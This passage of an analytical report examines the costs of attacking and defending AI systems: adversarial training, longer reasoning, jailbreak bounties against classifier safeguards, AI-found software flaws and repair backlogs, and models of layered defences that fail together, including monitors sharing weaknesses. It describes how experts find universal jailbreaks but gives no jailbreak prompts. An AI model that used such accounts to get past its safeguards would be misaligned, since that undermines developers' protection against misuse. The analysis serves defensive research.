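The long-run conclusion also depends on defences working against unfamiliar attacks. Larger models coped better with an attack that differed slightly from those in training, but none reliably resisted one that differed more. Real attackers can choose their method after seeing the defence. However, Howe and colleagues tested only adversarial training, and note that less compute-intensive ways of generating training examples, or several defences together, might produce a better slope.

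### Longer reasoning as a defence

Adversarial training uses compute once, before a developer releases a model. A developer can also defend a model by letting it reason for longer before each answer, which uses more inference-time compute. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested this second defence on two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They gave the models no adversarial training for these tasks and varied both the attacker's resources and the amount of reasoning.

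| Task | What the attacker wanted | Effect of more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and harder mathematics | A particular wrong answer | Attacks usually succeeded less often, in many cases almost never |
| Following unambiguous rules | A broken rule | Attacks succeeded less often |
| Answering questions from a web page | A particular word as output | Success fell to zero in most settings |
| Classifying images | A wrong label | Accuracy generally improved |
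| Resisting a set of known jailbreaks | Harmful information | Robustness rose almost steadily |
| Resisting misuse requests from an adaptive AI attacker | Information useful for misuse | Little evidence of improvement |

The last task was different because the rules were ambiguous. Much of the information had both harmless and harmful uses, and even human judges often disagreed about whether an answer broke the rules. More reasoning helps a model apply the rules it has, but it doesn't supply missing ones. Zaremba and colleagues attribute the attacker's success to a mismatch between the model's rules and the scoring rather than to a lack of robustness. That is a fair account of the experiment, but the attacker still obtained information relevant to the original request, which remains a problem for a developer trying to prevent misuse.

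Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three levels in between. The levels are numbered settings, so the slope depends on how much compute each one used. It would be about 0.5 if the highest level used four times as much compute as the lowest, and about 1 if it used twice as much. Each average comes from only 20 successful attacks.

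Longer reasoning makes every answer cost more, including those for the vast majority of users, who mean no harm. But it also improves ordinary answers, so a developer may already be paying for it. The cost of safety can then be close to zero or negative, as with InstructGPT.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that more reasoning made smaller open models more robust, but made them less robust if attackers had access to the intermediate steps. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning increases robustness more in models that are already robust. A developer who has done little adversarial training would therefore gain less from longer reasoning.

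### The time experts need

Outside testers generally can't tell how much each safeguard in a commercial system cost, but they can record how long it takes to get past the combined safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to defeat the safeguards of two models released six months apart. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, this meant that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours.

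For example, a task that took ten minutes would now take six hours and forty minutes. At the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid safety researchers in its automation study, the labour cost would rise from $25 to $1,000. That is a fortyfold increase but still a small sum, so lack of skill probably stops more attackers than lack of money.

The 40-fold figure compares two models on certain kinds of harmful request, so it doesn't show an industry-wide trend. The Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and the level of protection varied between companies. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason protection has improved for some requests in particular. Several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because testing couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

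### The running cost of classifier safeguards

Calculating a cost-exchange ratio also requires knowing how much the better protection cost the developer. Anthropic has published some of this information for its classifier safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes separate models that check users' requests and Claude's replies, and block material that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The classifiers learn from examples that another model generates from written rules, so Anthropic can revise the rules and retrain the classifiers when a new threat appears.

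Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who found a universal jailbreak for a prototype. About 183 people actively took part, for an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90 percent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of them reported a jailbreak that got the prototype to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. Anthropic paid out $95,000, or about $20 for each estimated hour, much less than a well-funded group could offer. The prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, far too much for a commercial product.

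A later version, covering chemical weapons, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. In automated tests, it blocked more than 95 percent of attacks, compared with 14 percent without classifiers. But the paid testers had attacked the prototype, not this version, so the study didn't establish that a single safeguard could be both affordable and strong against human attackers.

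In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on that point. They compared four versions by having paid testers attack each one using eight questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| Version | Running cost (first version = 100) | Real traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts |
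|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on requests and replies | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 |
| One check on the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 |
| Cheap check first, stronger check if suspicious | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 |
| Check on Claude's internal activity first, stronger check if suspicious | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 |

Checking each reply together with the request made the safeguard stronger but increased its compute use by half. Cunningham and colleagues then reduced compute use by sending only suspicious exchanges to the more demanding classifier. In the newest version, the first check reuses numbers that Claude already computed while writing its reply, so it needs almost no extra compute. This check passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second one.

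The table gives running costs relative to the first version, not to the cost of running Claude. If the first version added 23.7 percent to that cost, as the one Sharma and colleagues measured did, the newest would add about 0.8 percent. On $1 billion of serving costs, the safeguard's cost would fall from $237 million to about $8 million. That saving would be a measurable financial return on safety research, but the estimate is rough because the classifiers and the models they protect have changed.

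The newest version from Cunningham and colleagues refuses 0.050 percent of requests. They compare this with 0.38 percent in the earlier paper, but the improvement is smaller when measured against their own first version, which refused 0.073 percent. The newest version also refuses slightly more than the two before it. Some refusals may be correct, so at most 500 in every million requests are harmless and refused by mistake.

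The improvement in security is less certain than the saving in compute, because the testers found so few serious vulnerabilities. If the newest version were no more secure than the first, the expected number in 198,000 attempts would be 3.7, and the testers would still find one or none by chance about 12 percent of the time. The test questions and the rewards also changed between versions.

This history doesn't fit the slope from the 2024 experiments, because the compute needed to run the defence fell by more than 96 percent while serious vulnerabilities apparently became rarer. The slope measures the effect of adding compute to a given method, whereas a better method shifts the whole curve. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers catch more attacks, so more compute also helps, but Anthropic's largest saving came from research into where to use it. A full account would include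 spending on that research and on training the classifiers, as well as on running them.

### Whether higher attack costs are enough

There is good evidence that attacks on the best-protected models now take much more effort. Testers found four attacks that got Anthropic's first version in the table to answer all eight questions at half the normal detail, after an average of 27 hours. They found one such attack against the single check on the whole exchange, after 100 hours. Testers in the paid programme found none against the two later versions.

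Attacks can also make a model's answers worse. Two attacks of the kind that got past the earlier safeguards reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 74 percent to 49 percent and 32 percent. The difference between the two results suggests that a better attack might reduce accuracy less.

A test without a successful attack doesn't prove that a safeguard will hold. The first two-stage version got through the paid programme without a universal jailbreak, but Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme found some, using substantial effort and automated tools. The newest version has also withstood paid testing, which lasted an estimated 1,736 hours.

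Which of these findings matters more depends on the attacker. Sharma and colleagues consider a novice who needs help with every step of a long process and has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each one. For a ten-step process, the chance of getting detailed answers at every step is 0.6^10, or 0.6 percent. A safeguard that often fails could therefore still stop many novices, but it is much less likely to stop an expert who needs help with only one step. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, and that partial answers aren't enough.

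Sharing a jailbreak also reduces the effort per attacker. If 1,000 people use a jailbreak that took 100 hours to find, the search time averages six minutes per person. Much of a safeguard's value then depends on how quickly the developer notices the jailbreak and blocks it. Attackers can also switch to a less protected model, as discussed in a later section.

None of these figures gives a single cost-exchange ratio for AI safeguards. Howe and colleagues measured the compute needed to fool small classifiers 2 percent of the time, while the UK AI Security Institute measured the time experts needed to defeat a commercial system's safeguards. At $150 per expert hour and the earlier illustrative price of $3 per chip-hour, one expert hour costs as much as 50 chip-hours, but 50 chip-hours would not necessarily find what an expert finds in an hour.

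Automated tools already do some of the experts' work. If they come to do most of it, attackers could buy the equivalent of thousands of expert hours, and safeguards that now depend on a shortage of skilled people would weaken. To measure this risk, researchers could repeat the 2024 experiment on a commercial safeguard, varying the compute of both the classifier and an automated attacker.

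## Extra spending on finding and repairing software flaws

In software security, attackers and defenders can already buy much the same automated help. An AI model that finds a flaw can help the owner fix it or help a criminal break in. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the Claude models open to everyone block most security work for this reason. In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave a limited group of organisations access to Claude Mythos, its most capable models for security work. In October, it announced that defenders had found more than 33,000 serious flaws. They had repaired far fewer, and attackers could still exploit the rest.

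Restrictions on access may keep attackers behind for a while. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that safeguards stopped all 50 attacks that Anthropic simulated with the public version of Claude Opus 5.5. But Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, predicts that many other companies will soon have models as capable as Mythos.

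### From discovery to repair

According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, found another 5,500 by October. Of these flaws, 33,000 were rated critical or high in severity. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) adds that the data come from 33 reports and that organisations sorted their findings differently, so "high" may not mean the same thing at every company.

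Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* puts the number of patches, or code changes that remove a flaw, at just over 9,300. If each patch fixed one flaw, defenders had repaired about 7 percent of the total. Even if every patch fixed a serious flaw, roughly 70 percent of the 33,000 serious flaws would still have been open. Some partners may not have reported all their patches, so the share repaired could be higher.

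Anthropic's May update gives more detail on one batch. Claude Mythos Preview had flagged 6,202 flaws as serious in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of them and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, including 175 that it sent unchecked because maintainers had asked for them directly. The maintainers had patched 75 of the 530.

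Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. That average probably leaves out the slowest repairs, which were still unfinished. But by industry convention, maintainers have 90 days before anyone publishes the details, so many of the 530 flaws weren't yet overdue for a patch.

Later counts still show a large backlog. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) analyses Anthropic's public ledger of its open-source findings. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives another tally, taken from the company's disclosure programme.

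| Count | Flaws | Patched | Share patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious open-source flaws reported to maintainers by May | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| All flaws found by partners and Anthropic, October | about 134,500 | over 9,300 | 7% |
| All findings in the open-source ledger, early November | 37,966 | 217 | 0.6% |
| Flaws in the disclosure programme, late November | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The 0.6 percent makes repair look worse than it is, because the ledger's total probably includes many findings that nobody has checked. By May, reviewers had checked only 1,900 of 23,019 findings of all severities, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*. The ledger can also be out of date. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) notes that Anthropic didn't update it between May and early September. Even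 so, VulnCheck counted nearly 12,000 new findings and only 15 new fixes over the next two months.

Finding more flaws can slow repairs, because somebody has to read every report. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were short of time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, judged that 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's free scanning service did not describe vulnerabilities. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of known flaws to Anthropic and found evidence of attackers using only two of them. Repairing a flaw that no attacker would have used prevents no harm, though nobody can be sure in advance which flaws those are.

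Repairing the flaws need not be expensive. Anthropic estimated in May that it had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source code. If each took one person two weeks of full-time work, the repairs would take 150 years of labour and cost about $47 million at $150 an hour. The two-week figure probably includes a lot of waiting, so the real cost could be well below that. Even $47 million is small compared with Anthropic's compute bill, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The work requires people who know each project well, and many of them are volunteers. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that it had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, and announced tools and staff to help defenders.

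### When both sides spend more

In 2019, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe examined what happens when attackers and defenders both increase their spending. For computer systems, they concluded that equal increases tend to help the attacker when spending is low and the defender when it is high, according to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025).

An attacker can use any flaw the defender has missed, so the defender has to find them all. If neither side searches much, they seldom find the same flaw, so almost everything the attacker finds is still unrepaired. But a system whose code doesn't change has a limited number of flaws. A defender who searches long enough can find and repair nearly all of them, which makes most of the attacker's discoveries useless.

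For example, suppose a program has 20 flaws. One unit of searching finds half of them, and each further unit finds half of those that remain. After x units, each side has found a share

q = 1 − 2^(−x).

If the two sides search independently and the defender repairs a share ρ of what it finds, the attacker has

20 × q × (1 − ρq)

usable flaws on average.

| Units of searching by each side | Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if the defender repairs everything it finds | Usable flaws if it repairs 12% |
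|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16% | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 29% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 50% | 5.0 | 9.4 |
| 2 | 75% | 3.8 | 13.7 |
| 4 | 94% | 1.2 | 16.6 |
| 8 | 99.6% | 0.1 | 17.5 |

In this example, both sides increase their spending on searching for flaws equally. If the defender repairs every flaw it finds, the attacker gains from extra spending up to one unit and loses after that. If the defender repairs 12 percent, as in Anthropic's disclosure programme, the attacker gains at every level of spending. Extra spending starts to favour the defender only if the defender repairs more than half of the flaws it finds. Funding only discovery can therefore leave defenders worse off if attackers increase their spending by the same amount.

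Real systems also change, and Murphy and Stone point out that new features bring new flaws and that even a patch can introduce one. Some flaws matter much more than others, and some attacks need several flaws at once. The two searches may not be independent. If both sides use similar AI models, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps whichever side acts first.

### A race to find and repair

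*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) treats the contest over a flaw as a race between a defender and an attacker. It is a Stackelberg game, meaning that one side commits first and the other sees that choice before responding. The defender sets its budget, and the attacker then decides how hard to search. The paper is about flaws in AI systems, such as instructions hidden in a document that an AI assistant reads, but the reasoning also applies to ordinary software.

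The defender spends money to raise two rates. The discovery rate, m, is how quickly it finds and closes a flaw before anyone exploits it. The repair rate, μ, is how quickly it ends a break-in that has already happened. A flaw that the defender has found but not patched adds nothing to m, so the large totals from Glasswing don't measure m.

The attacker chooses an effort, a, and finds the flaw at rate ra, where r measures how productive the search is. Its chance of getting there first is ra / (ra + m), and a break-in lasts 1/μ on average. If access is worth v per unit of time and each unit of effort costs c, the attacker expects to gain

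(v / μ) × ra / (ra + m) − ca.

The first small amount of effort brings in vr / (mμ) per unit and costs c. Further effort brings in less, so if the first bit doesn't pay, none does. Attack therefore stops paying when

m × μ ≥ vr / c.

Below that threshold, the chance of a break-in is

1 − √(mμc / (vr)).

Suppose m and μ are both 1 and the threshold is 4, which makes the chance of a break-in 50 percent. If AI doubles the speed at which both sides find flaws, m and r both double and the chance stays at 50 percent. If the defender's findings pile up without patches, only r doubles, and the chance rises to 65 percent. If the defender doubles its repair rate as well as its discovery rate, the chance falls to 29 percent. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that defenders eventually gain the advantage because flaws run out, but this model covers one flaw at a time, so equal improvements in searching cancel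 out.

### When to buy discovery, repair or neither

Majumdar and Chavan work through a case with the same starting rates and threshold. A break-in costs the defender 8 for each unit of time that it lasts, so without extra spending the expected loss is

8 × 0.5 × 1 = 4.

At the starting point, raising the discovery rate saves the defender 2 per unit, and raising the repair rate saves 6 per unit. The defender should buy neither if discovery costs at least 2 per unit and repair at least 6. It should buy enough to stop attacks altogether if discovery costs 1 or less, or if repair costs 0.25 or less. At prices in between, it should buy some of one or both and accept that attacks will continue.

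The table gives the best version of each plan if discovery costs 1.5 per unit and repair costs 2. Majumdar and Chavan report the rates and probabilities for the plan with spending on both discovery and repair, and the costs follow from their formulas.

| Plan | Discovery rate | Repair rate | Extra spending | Chance of a break-in | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy neither | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 50% | 4.00 | 4.00 |
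| Buy discovery only | 1.78 | 1.00 | 1.17 | 33% | 2.67 | 3.83 |
| Buy repair only | 1.00 | 1.65 | 1.30 | 36% | 1.74 | 3.03 |
| Buy both | 1.09 | 1.63 | 1.40 | 33% | 1.63 | 3.03 |
| Stop attacks altogether | 2.31 | 1.73 | 3.43 | 0% | 0 | 3.43 |

Buying both discovery and repair is the cheapest plan, but only by a fraction of a percent. Nearly all of the saving comes from faster repair, even though repair costs more per unit than discovery. Faster repair shortens any break-in and gives the attacker less reason to search for flaws, because access would soon end. Stopping attacks altogether is better than buying neither, but it costs 2.03 more than buying both and removes a remaining expected loss of only 1.63.

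Repair becomes more important as attacks get cheaper. In another case, discovery costs 0.6, repair costs 1.2, and the attacker's cost of effort falls to an eighth of its starting value. The defender should buy no extra discovery and raise its repair rate to 2.4. Its total cost is 4.10, compared with 6.57 if it can only buy discovery.

Majumdar and Chavan chose these numbers for illustration and did not take them from real attacks. Their result also depends on attackers earning money for as long as they stay inside a system. A repair the next day does little against a thief who copies a customer database within an hour, so the money would be better spent on closing flaws before such a theft.

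### More protection for more capable systems

AI systems are also software that attackers can break into. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a firm that decides how widely to use AI and how much to spend on defending it. The model applies to firms whose security controls lag behind the AI they use. Such firms tend to give a more capable system more data, more connections to other systems and more freedom to act, so an intruder who takes it over can do more damage. In a survey Choi cites, 74 percent of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than they needed.

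Let K be the size of the loss multiplied by the system's capability, and let z be the defence spending for each unit of AI the firm uses. The chance of a breach is 1 / (1 + z), and the cost per unit of AI is

z + K / (1 + z).

An extra unit of defence costs 1 and reduces the expected loss by K / (1 + z)². The best budget makes these equal, which gives

z = √K − 1.

If K is 4, the firm should spend 1 unit on defence per unit of AI, and the chance of a breach is 50 percent. If K is 9, it should spend 2 units, and the chance falls to 33 percent. The expected loss per unit of AI still rises from 2 to 3, because each breach does more damage. If K is 1 or less, extra defence costs more than it saves, so the firm should buy none.

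A firm can therefore end up using less AI when its system improves. Choi also includes readiness, which is how well a firm has organised its work to benefit from AI. With loss size and readiness both at 4, a firm with a system of capability 1 uses 2 units of AI and 2 units of defence. If capability rises to 2.25, the firm uses only 1.25 units of AI but 2.5 units of defence. AI use recovers once capability exceeds the loss size. Firms can avoid much of this problem by giving each system only the access its task requires, so that capability no longer increases the damage.

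A breach can also hurt customers and other firms. Suppose K is 4 when a firm counts only its own losses and 9 when it counts everyone's. The firm will buy 1 unit of defence for each unit of AI, although 2 would be best for society.

### Organisations that repair slowly

Murphy and Stone argue that many defenders don't respond sensibly to the danger, although these budget models assume they do. They describe "trailing-edge organizations", which depend on old software, have too few security staff and install patches late. In a British government survey they cite, only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40 percent used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Most of a software maker's customers can therefore remain exposed even when it repairs a flaw promptly.

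Neglecting security may have made financial sense until now, because skilled attackers are scarce and a small manufacturer may not be worth their time. If breaking in takes $5,000 of labour and brings in $2,000 on average, a profit-seeking criminal will leave the firm alone. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the firm becomes a profitable target. Murphy and Stone expect such firms to invest more in security, but probably only after attacks have done substantial damage.

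AI can also shorten the time between the discovery of a flaw and the first attack. Murphy and Stone cite a 2017 study in which researchers needed about three weeks on average to turn a flaw into a working method of attack. If an attacker starts when a patch comes out and needs three weeks, a firm that takes two weeks to install the patch is safe. If AI reduces the three weeks to one day, the same firm is exposed for 13 days.

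Anthropic plans to shorten the disclosure period for serious flaws from the usual 90 days to 30, starting in January 2027. This may encourage faster repair, but overloaded maintainers will have less time before the details become public. Even if better-run companies repair flaws quickly, slower ones will remain in danger because attackers can choose their targets.

### Finding flaws before release

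Companies have a much better record of fixing flaws in code they own. Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox 150. Businesses using another Anthropic tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this largely to the businesses fixing their own code instead of waiting for volunteers. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, although EconoTimes doesn't report how many Anthropic found.

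Owners can also search for flaws before anyone else sees the program. Murphy and Stone give the example of Google, which used AI to find a flaw in the SQLite database software that human reviewers had missed, and had it repaired before release. Suppose a company in Majumdar and Chavan's model finds and closes each flaw at a rate of 1 a month. After three months of testing before release, a given flaw has an e^(−3), or 5 percent, chance of surviving. Attackers who search at the same rate after release therefore have far fewer flaws to find. This head start is smaller for open-source projects that develop their code in public, and it doesn't help software already in use.

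Another approach is to limit the code that outsiders can reach. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes an Anthropic study that searched 25 open-source projects for code exposed to outsiders without good reason. OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, exposed 4,500 lines of experimental code to people who had not logged in. After Anthropic reported this, the developers blocked their access to about 20 percent of the code. This protects against every flaw in the closed-off code, including those nobody has found.

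Majumdar and Chavan's mathematics shows how much testing broad repairs can save. Suppose a system is vulnerable to 100 attacks and testers try one at random in each round. If every repair blocks a single attack, the testers need about 519 rounds on average to block all 100. If the attacks fall into ten families of ten and every repair blocks a whole family, they need about 29 rounds.

But the calculation assumes that repairs last and that no new attacks become possible. If a system keeps growing, new attacks may keep appearing, so defenders could eventually block each one and still always have others left to block. AI could worsen this problem by helping companies write more software, or ease it by helping them write safer software.

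The second International AI Safety Report, published two months before Project Glasswing began, left open whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. Glasswing hasn't settled the question, because attackers don't publish how many flaws they have found. The answer may also differ between a browser maker that can repair its own code within days and a small firm that takes months to install updates.

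## Airport screening, AI safeguards and attacks on the unprotected part

When attackers can choose their targets, stronger protection in one place may only send them somewhere else. Some of the best-known evidence comes from counts of hijackings, kidnappings and other terrorist attacks before and after American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors in 1973.

### Metal detectors

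Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, studied quarterly counts of transnational attacks, which are attacks that involve people or interests from more than one country, from 1968 to 1988. Their method, vector autoregression, predicts the number of attacks of each kind from recent numbers of that kind and of the others. They combined it with a variable that switches from 0 to 1 when a policy begins. With only one kind of attack and one quarter of memory, the equation would be

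y(t) = c + a × y(t − 1) + b × D(t),

where y is the number of attacks in a quarter, D is the policy variable, and a, b and c are constants estimated from the data. The policy changes the count by b at first and by b / (1 − a) in the long run. If b is −3 and a is 0.5, there are 3 fewer hijackings in the first quarter and eventually 6 fewer in each quarter. The full method has an equation for each kind of attack, so it can also pick up a rise in kidnappings when hijackings fall.

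After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats became less common. But kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold hostages, became more common. Fortifying embassies similarly led to fewer barricade missions but more assassinations in the long run. In the University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, Enders explains that terrorist groups economise on scarce resources much as businesses do, so they switch to similar attacks when one kind starts to require more resources.

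*The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies* (Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, 2006) pooled the results of five studies of airport security, including this one. On average, hijackings fell by about 6.3 per period, usually a quarter, and other attacks rose by about 6.8. The average across all the findings was a fall of 0.96 attacks, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of 2.9 to a rise of 1.0, so the data are consistent with no overall benefit.

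That average is weaker evidence than it looks. It is the mean change across separate findings, not the change in the total number of attacks. If hijackings fall by 6 while kidnappings and assassinations each rise by 4, the mean change is about 0.7, but the total rises by 2. Most of the studies also drew on the same chronology of terrorist events, so they aren't five independent tests. Lum and colleagues offer the pooled figures only as an illustration. CrimeSolutions, a US government site that rates crime-prevention methods, points out that the data end in 1996 and may not apply to today's airports.

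Counting attacks also gives a hijacking without casualties the same weight as an assassination. According to the US National Science Foundation, Sandler concluded that when terrorists attacked people instead of protected buildings, there may have been fewer recorded incidents but more human harm.

### Chip cards

Payment cards are a similar case with better official figures. Cards with a microchip are harder to copy than those with only a magnetic strip, but the chip does little to prevent online purchases with a stolen card number. Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018), in *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, report that the chip's share of in-person card payments in the United States, by value, rose from 3.2 percent in 2015 to 26.4 percent in 2016. In-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion to $2.91 billion, while remote card fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. The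 overall fraud rate barely changed, from $13.55 to $13.46 per $10,000 of payments.

Remote fraud would have grown anyway, because people were shopping online more. The study's fraud rates imply that remote payments grew by about 11 percent. If remote fraud had grown at the same pace, it would have been about $0.8 billion lower in 2016. In-person fraud was about $0.9 billion lower than it would have been at the 2015 rate. The two amounts are close, as they would be if all the missing in-person fraud had moved to remote payments, but the figures can't show whether the same criminals switched.

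Britain adopted chip cards earlier, and Credit Connect's *Chip and PIN hits 20 year milestone* reports a 95 percent fall in losses from counterfeit cards over two decades. The consumer organisation Which? reports that remote purchase fraud still cost £423.5 million in 2025.

### The weakest link

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described the general problem in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). He imagined a low-lying island where each resident builds part of the sea wall. The water comes in at the lowest section, so raising any other section protects nobody, and the island's protection equals the smallest contribution. Hirshleifer contrasted this with cases where contributions add up and cases where only the largest one counts.

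The same three rules apply to attacks. Suppose a system has two protected parts, each costing an attacker 10 to get past, and the defender has 90 to spend. Each unit spent on a part raises the attacker's cost there by 1.

| What the attacker must do | Rule for the attacker's cost | 90 spent on one part | 45 spent on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get past either part | Smallest | 10 | 55 |
| Get past both parts separately | Sum | 110 | 110 |
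| Find one method that works on both | Largest | 100 | 55 |

If the parts are alternative routes, spending 90 on one achieves nothing, because the attacker takes the other for 10. Dividing the money evenly raises the cost of each route to 55. If the parts are successive barriers, the attacker has to pay for both, and the total is 110 however the defender divides the 90. In the last row, the barriers share a weakness, so an attacker who can get past the stronger one gets past the weaker one at no extra cost.

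Alternative routes also reduce the return on well-planned spending. Suppose an attacker has three routes, which cost 10, 20 and 60. The defender should spend the first 10 on the cheapest route, which raises the attacker's cost by 10. Two routes then cost 20, and the defender has to make both more expensive, so each unit spent adds only half a unit to the attacker's cost. Once both cost 60, the defender has to raise the cost of all three, and each unit adds a third. The cost-exchange ratio therefore falls from 1 to 0.5 to 0.33, even though each safeguard works as well as before.

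Hal Varian applied Hirshleifer's rules to computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004). When each part has a different owner, the safety of the whole system depends on the owner with the least to gain from protection relative to its cost. If one company would pay for a protection level of 55 and another for only 20, the first has no reason to go beyond 20. Adding owners makes such a system less reliable, because it becomes more likely that one of them will do very little. But Hirshleifer found that people underinvest less in these cases than when contributions add up, because nobody can count on a neighbour to make up for a weak section.

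This suggests looking for a step that every attacker must take. If an attacker can use either of two routes, each costing 10, and must then pass a final barrier that also costs 10, an attack costs 20. Spending 90 on the final barrier raises this to 110, while splitting the 90 evenly between the two routes raises it only to 65.

### When layers fail together

Successive barriers work best when they fail for different reasons. If each of two barriers stops 90 percent of attempts and their failures are independent, only 1 percent get past both. If instead 5 percent of attempts exploit a weakness that the barriers share, each barrier can still stop 90 percent overall, but about 5.3 percent of attempts get past both. Testing each barrier separately would give the same result in both cases.

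AI safeguards can share weaknesses. For example, a developer may train two filters on the same examples, or use a model to monitor a copy of itself. Two safeguards may also depend on the same login or server. A second safeguard with a different design may then add more protection than a stronger version of the first, even if it catches fewer attacks when tested alone.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) analyses this problem for financial firms that use AI agents built on the same underlying model. Suppose 100 agents each have a 1 percent chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, one agent fails on an average day and the firms can cover for it. If all the failures come from a flaw in the shared model, the average is the same, but every agent fails on one day in a hundred. Adding more agents built on that model doesn't reduce this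 risk. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that regulators should limit dependence on any single model beforehand, because monitoring can't remove the shared exposure.

### Defence that gives attackers a reason to invest

The examples so far hold the attacker's abilities fixed. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models a defender and an attacker who both invest in AI for computer security. The attacker's investment strengthens its attacks and also makes the defender's existing tools less effective. Because the value of weakening defences depends on how much defence there is, a bigger defence budget can make the attacker's investment more worthwhile.

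The chance of a breach is

q = q₀h / (q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δds)).

Here q₀ is the chance before either side uses AI, d is the defender's investment, and s measures how well the defender uses the warning signs it collects. The attacker's investment raises h, the strength of its attacks, and lowers δ, the effectiveness of each unit of defence. Bono calls the loss in δ the adversarial discount.

For example, suppose q₀ is 50 percent, s is 1, and the attacker chooses only whether to buy AI. Buying it raises h from 1 to 1.5 and lowers δ from 1 to 0.5. A breach is worth 100 to the attacker and the AI costs 15, so the attacker buys the AI if it raises the chance of a breach by more than 15 percentage points.

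| Defender's investment | Breach chance without attacker's AI | Breach chance with attacker's AI | Increase, in points | Breach chance after the attacker decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 60.0% | 10.0 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 40.0% | 54.5% | 14.5 | 40.0% |
| 1 | 33.3% | 50.0% | 16.7 | 50.0% |
| 4 | 16.7% | 33.3% | 16.7 | 33.3% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 20.0% | 11.7 | 8.3% |

Doubling the defence from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of a breach from 40 to 50 percent, because it gives the attacker a reason to buy AI. A much larger defence makes the purchase unprofitable again.

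This reversal depends on the attacker having to pay a lump sum before it can use AI. Bono thinks that cost has almost disappeared and that attackers now use AI whatever the defender does. If the attacker can invest any amount, its best investment may still rise and then fall as defence grows, unless the discount is very mild or very steep. Under certain conditions, the attacker's and defender's budgets also each settle at a level that doesn't depend on where they started. A defender that invests late then ends up no worse off but suffers more breaches along the way.

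Bono's model isn't based on measurements of attacks, and nobody has estimated δ for a real AI safeguard. The experiments on language models described earlier didn't measure how much attackers choose to invest when a defence improves.

### Several points of attack

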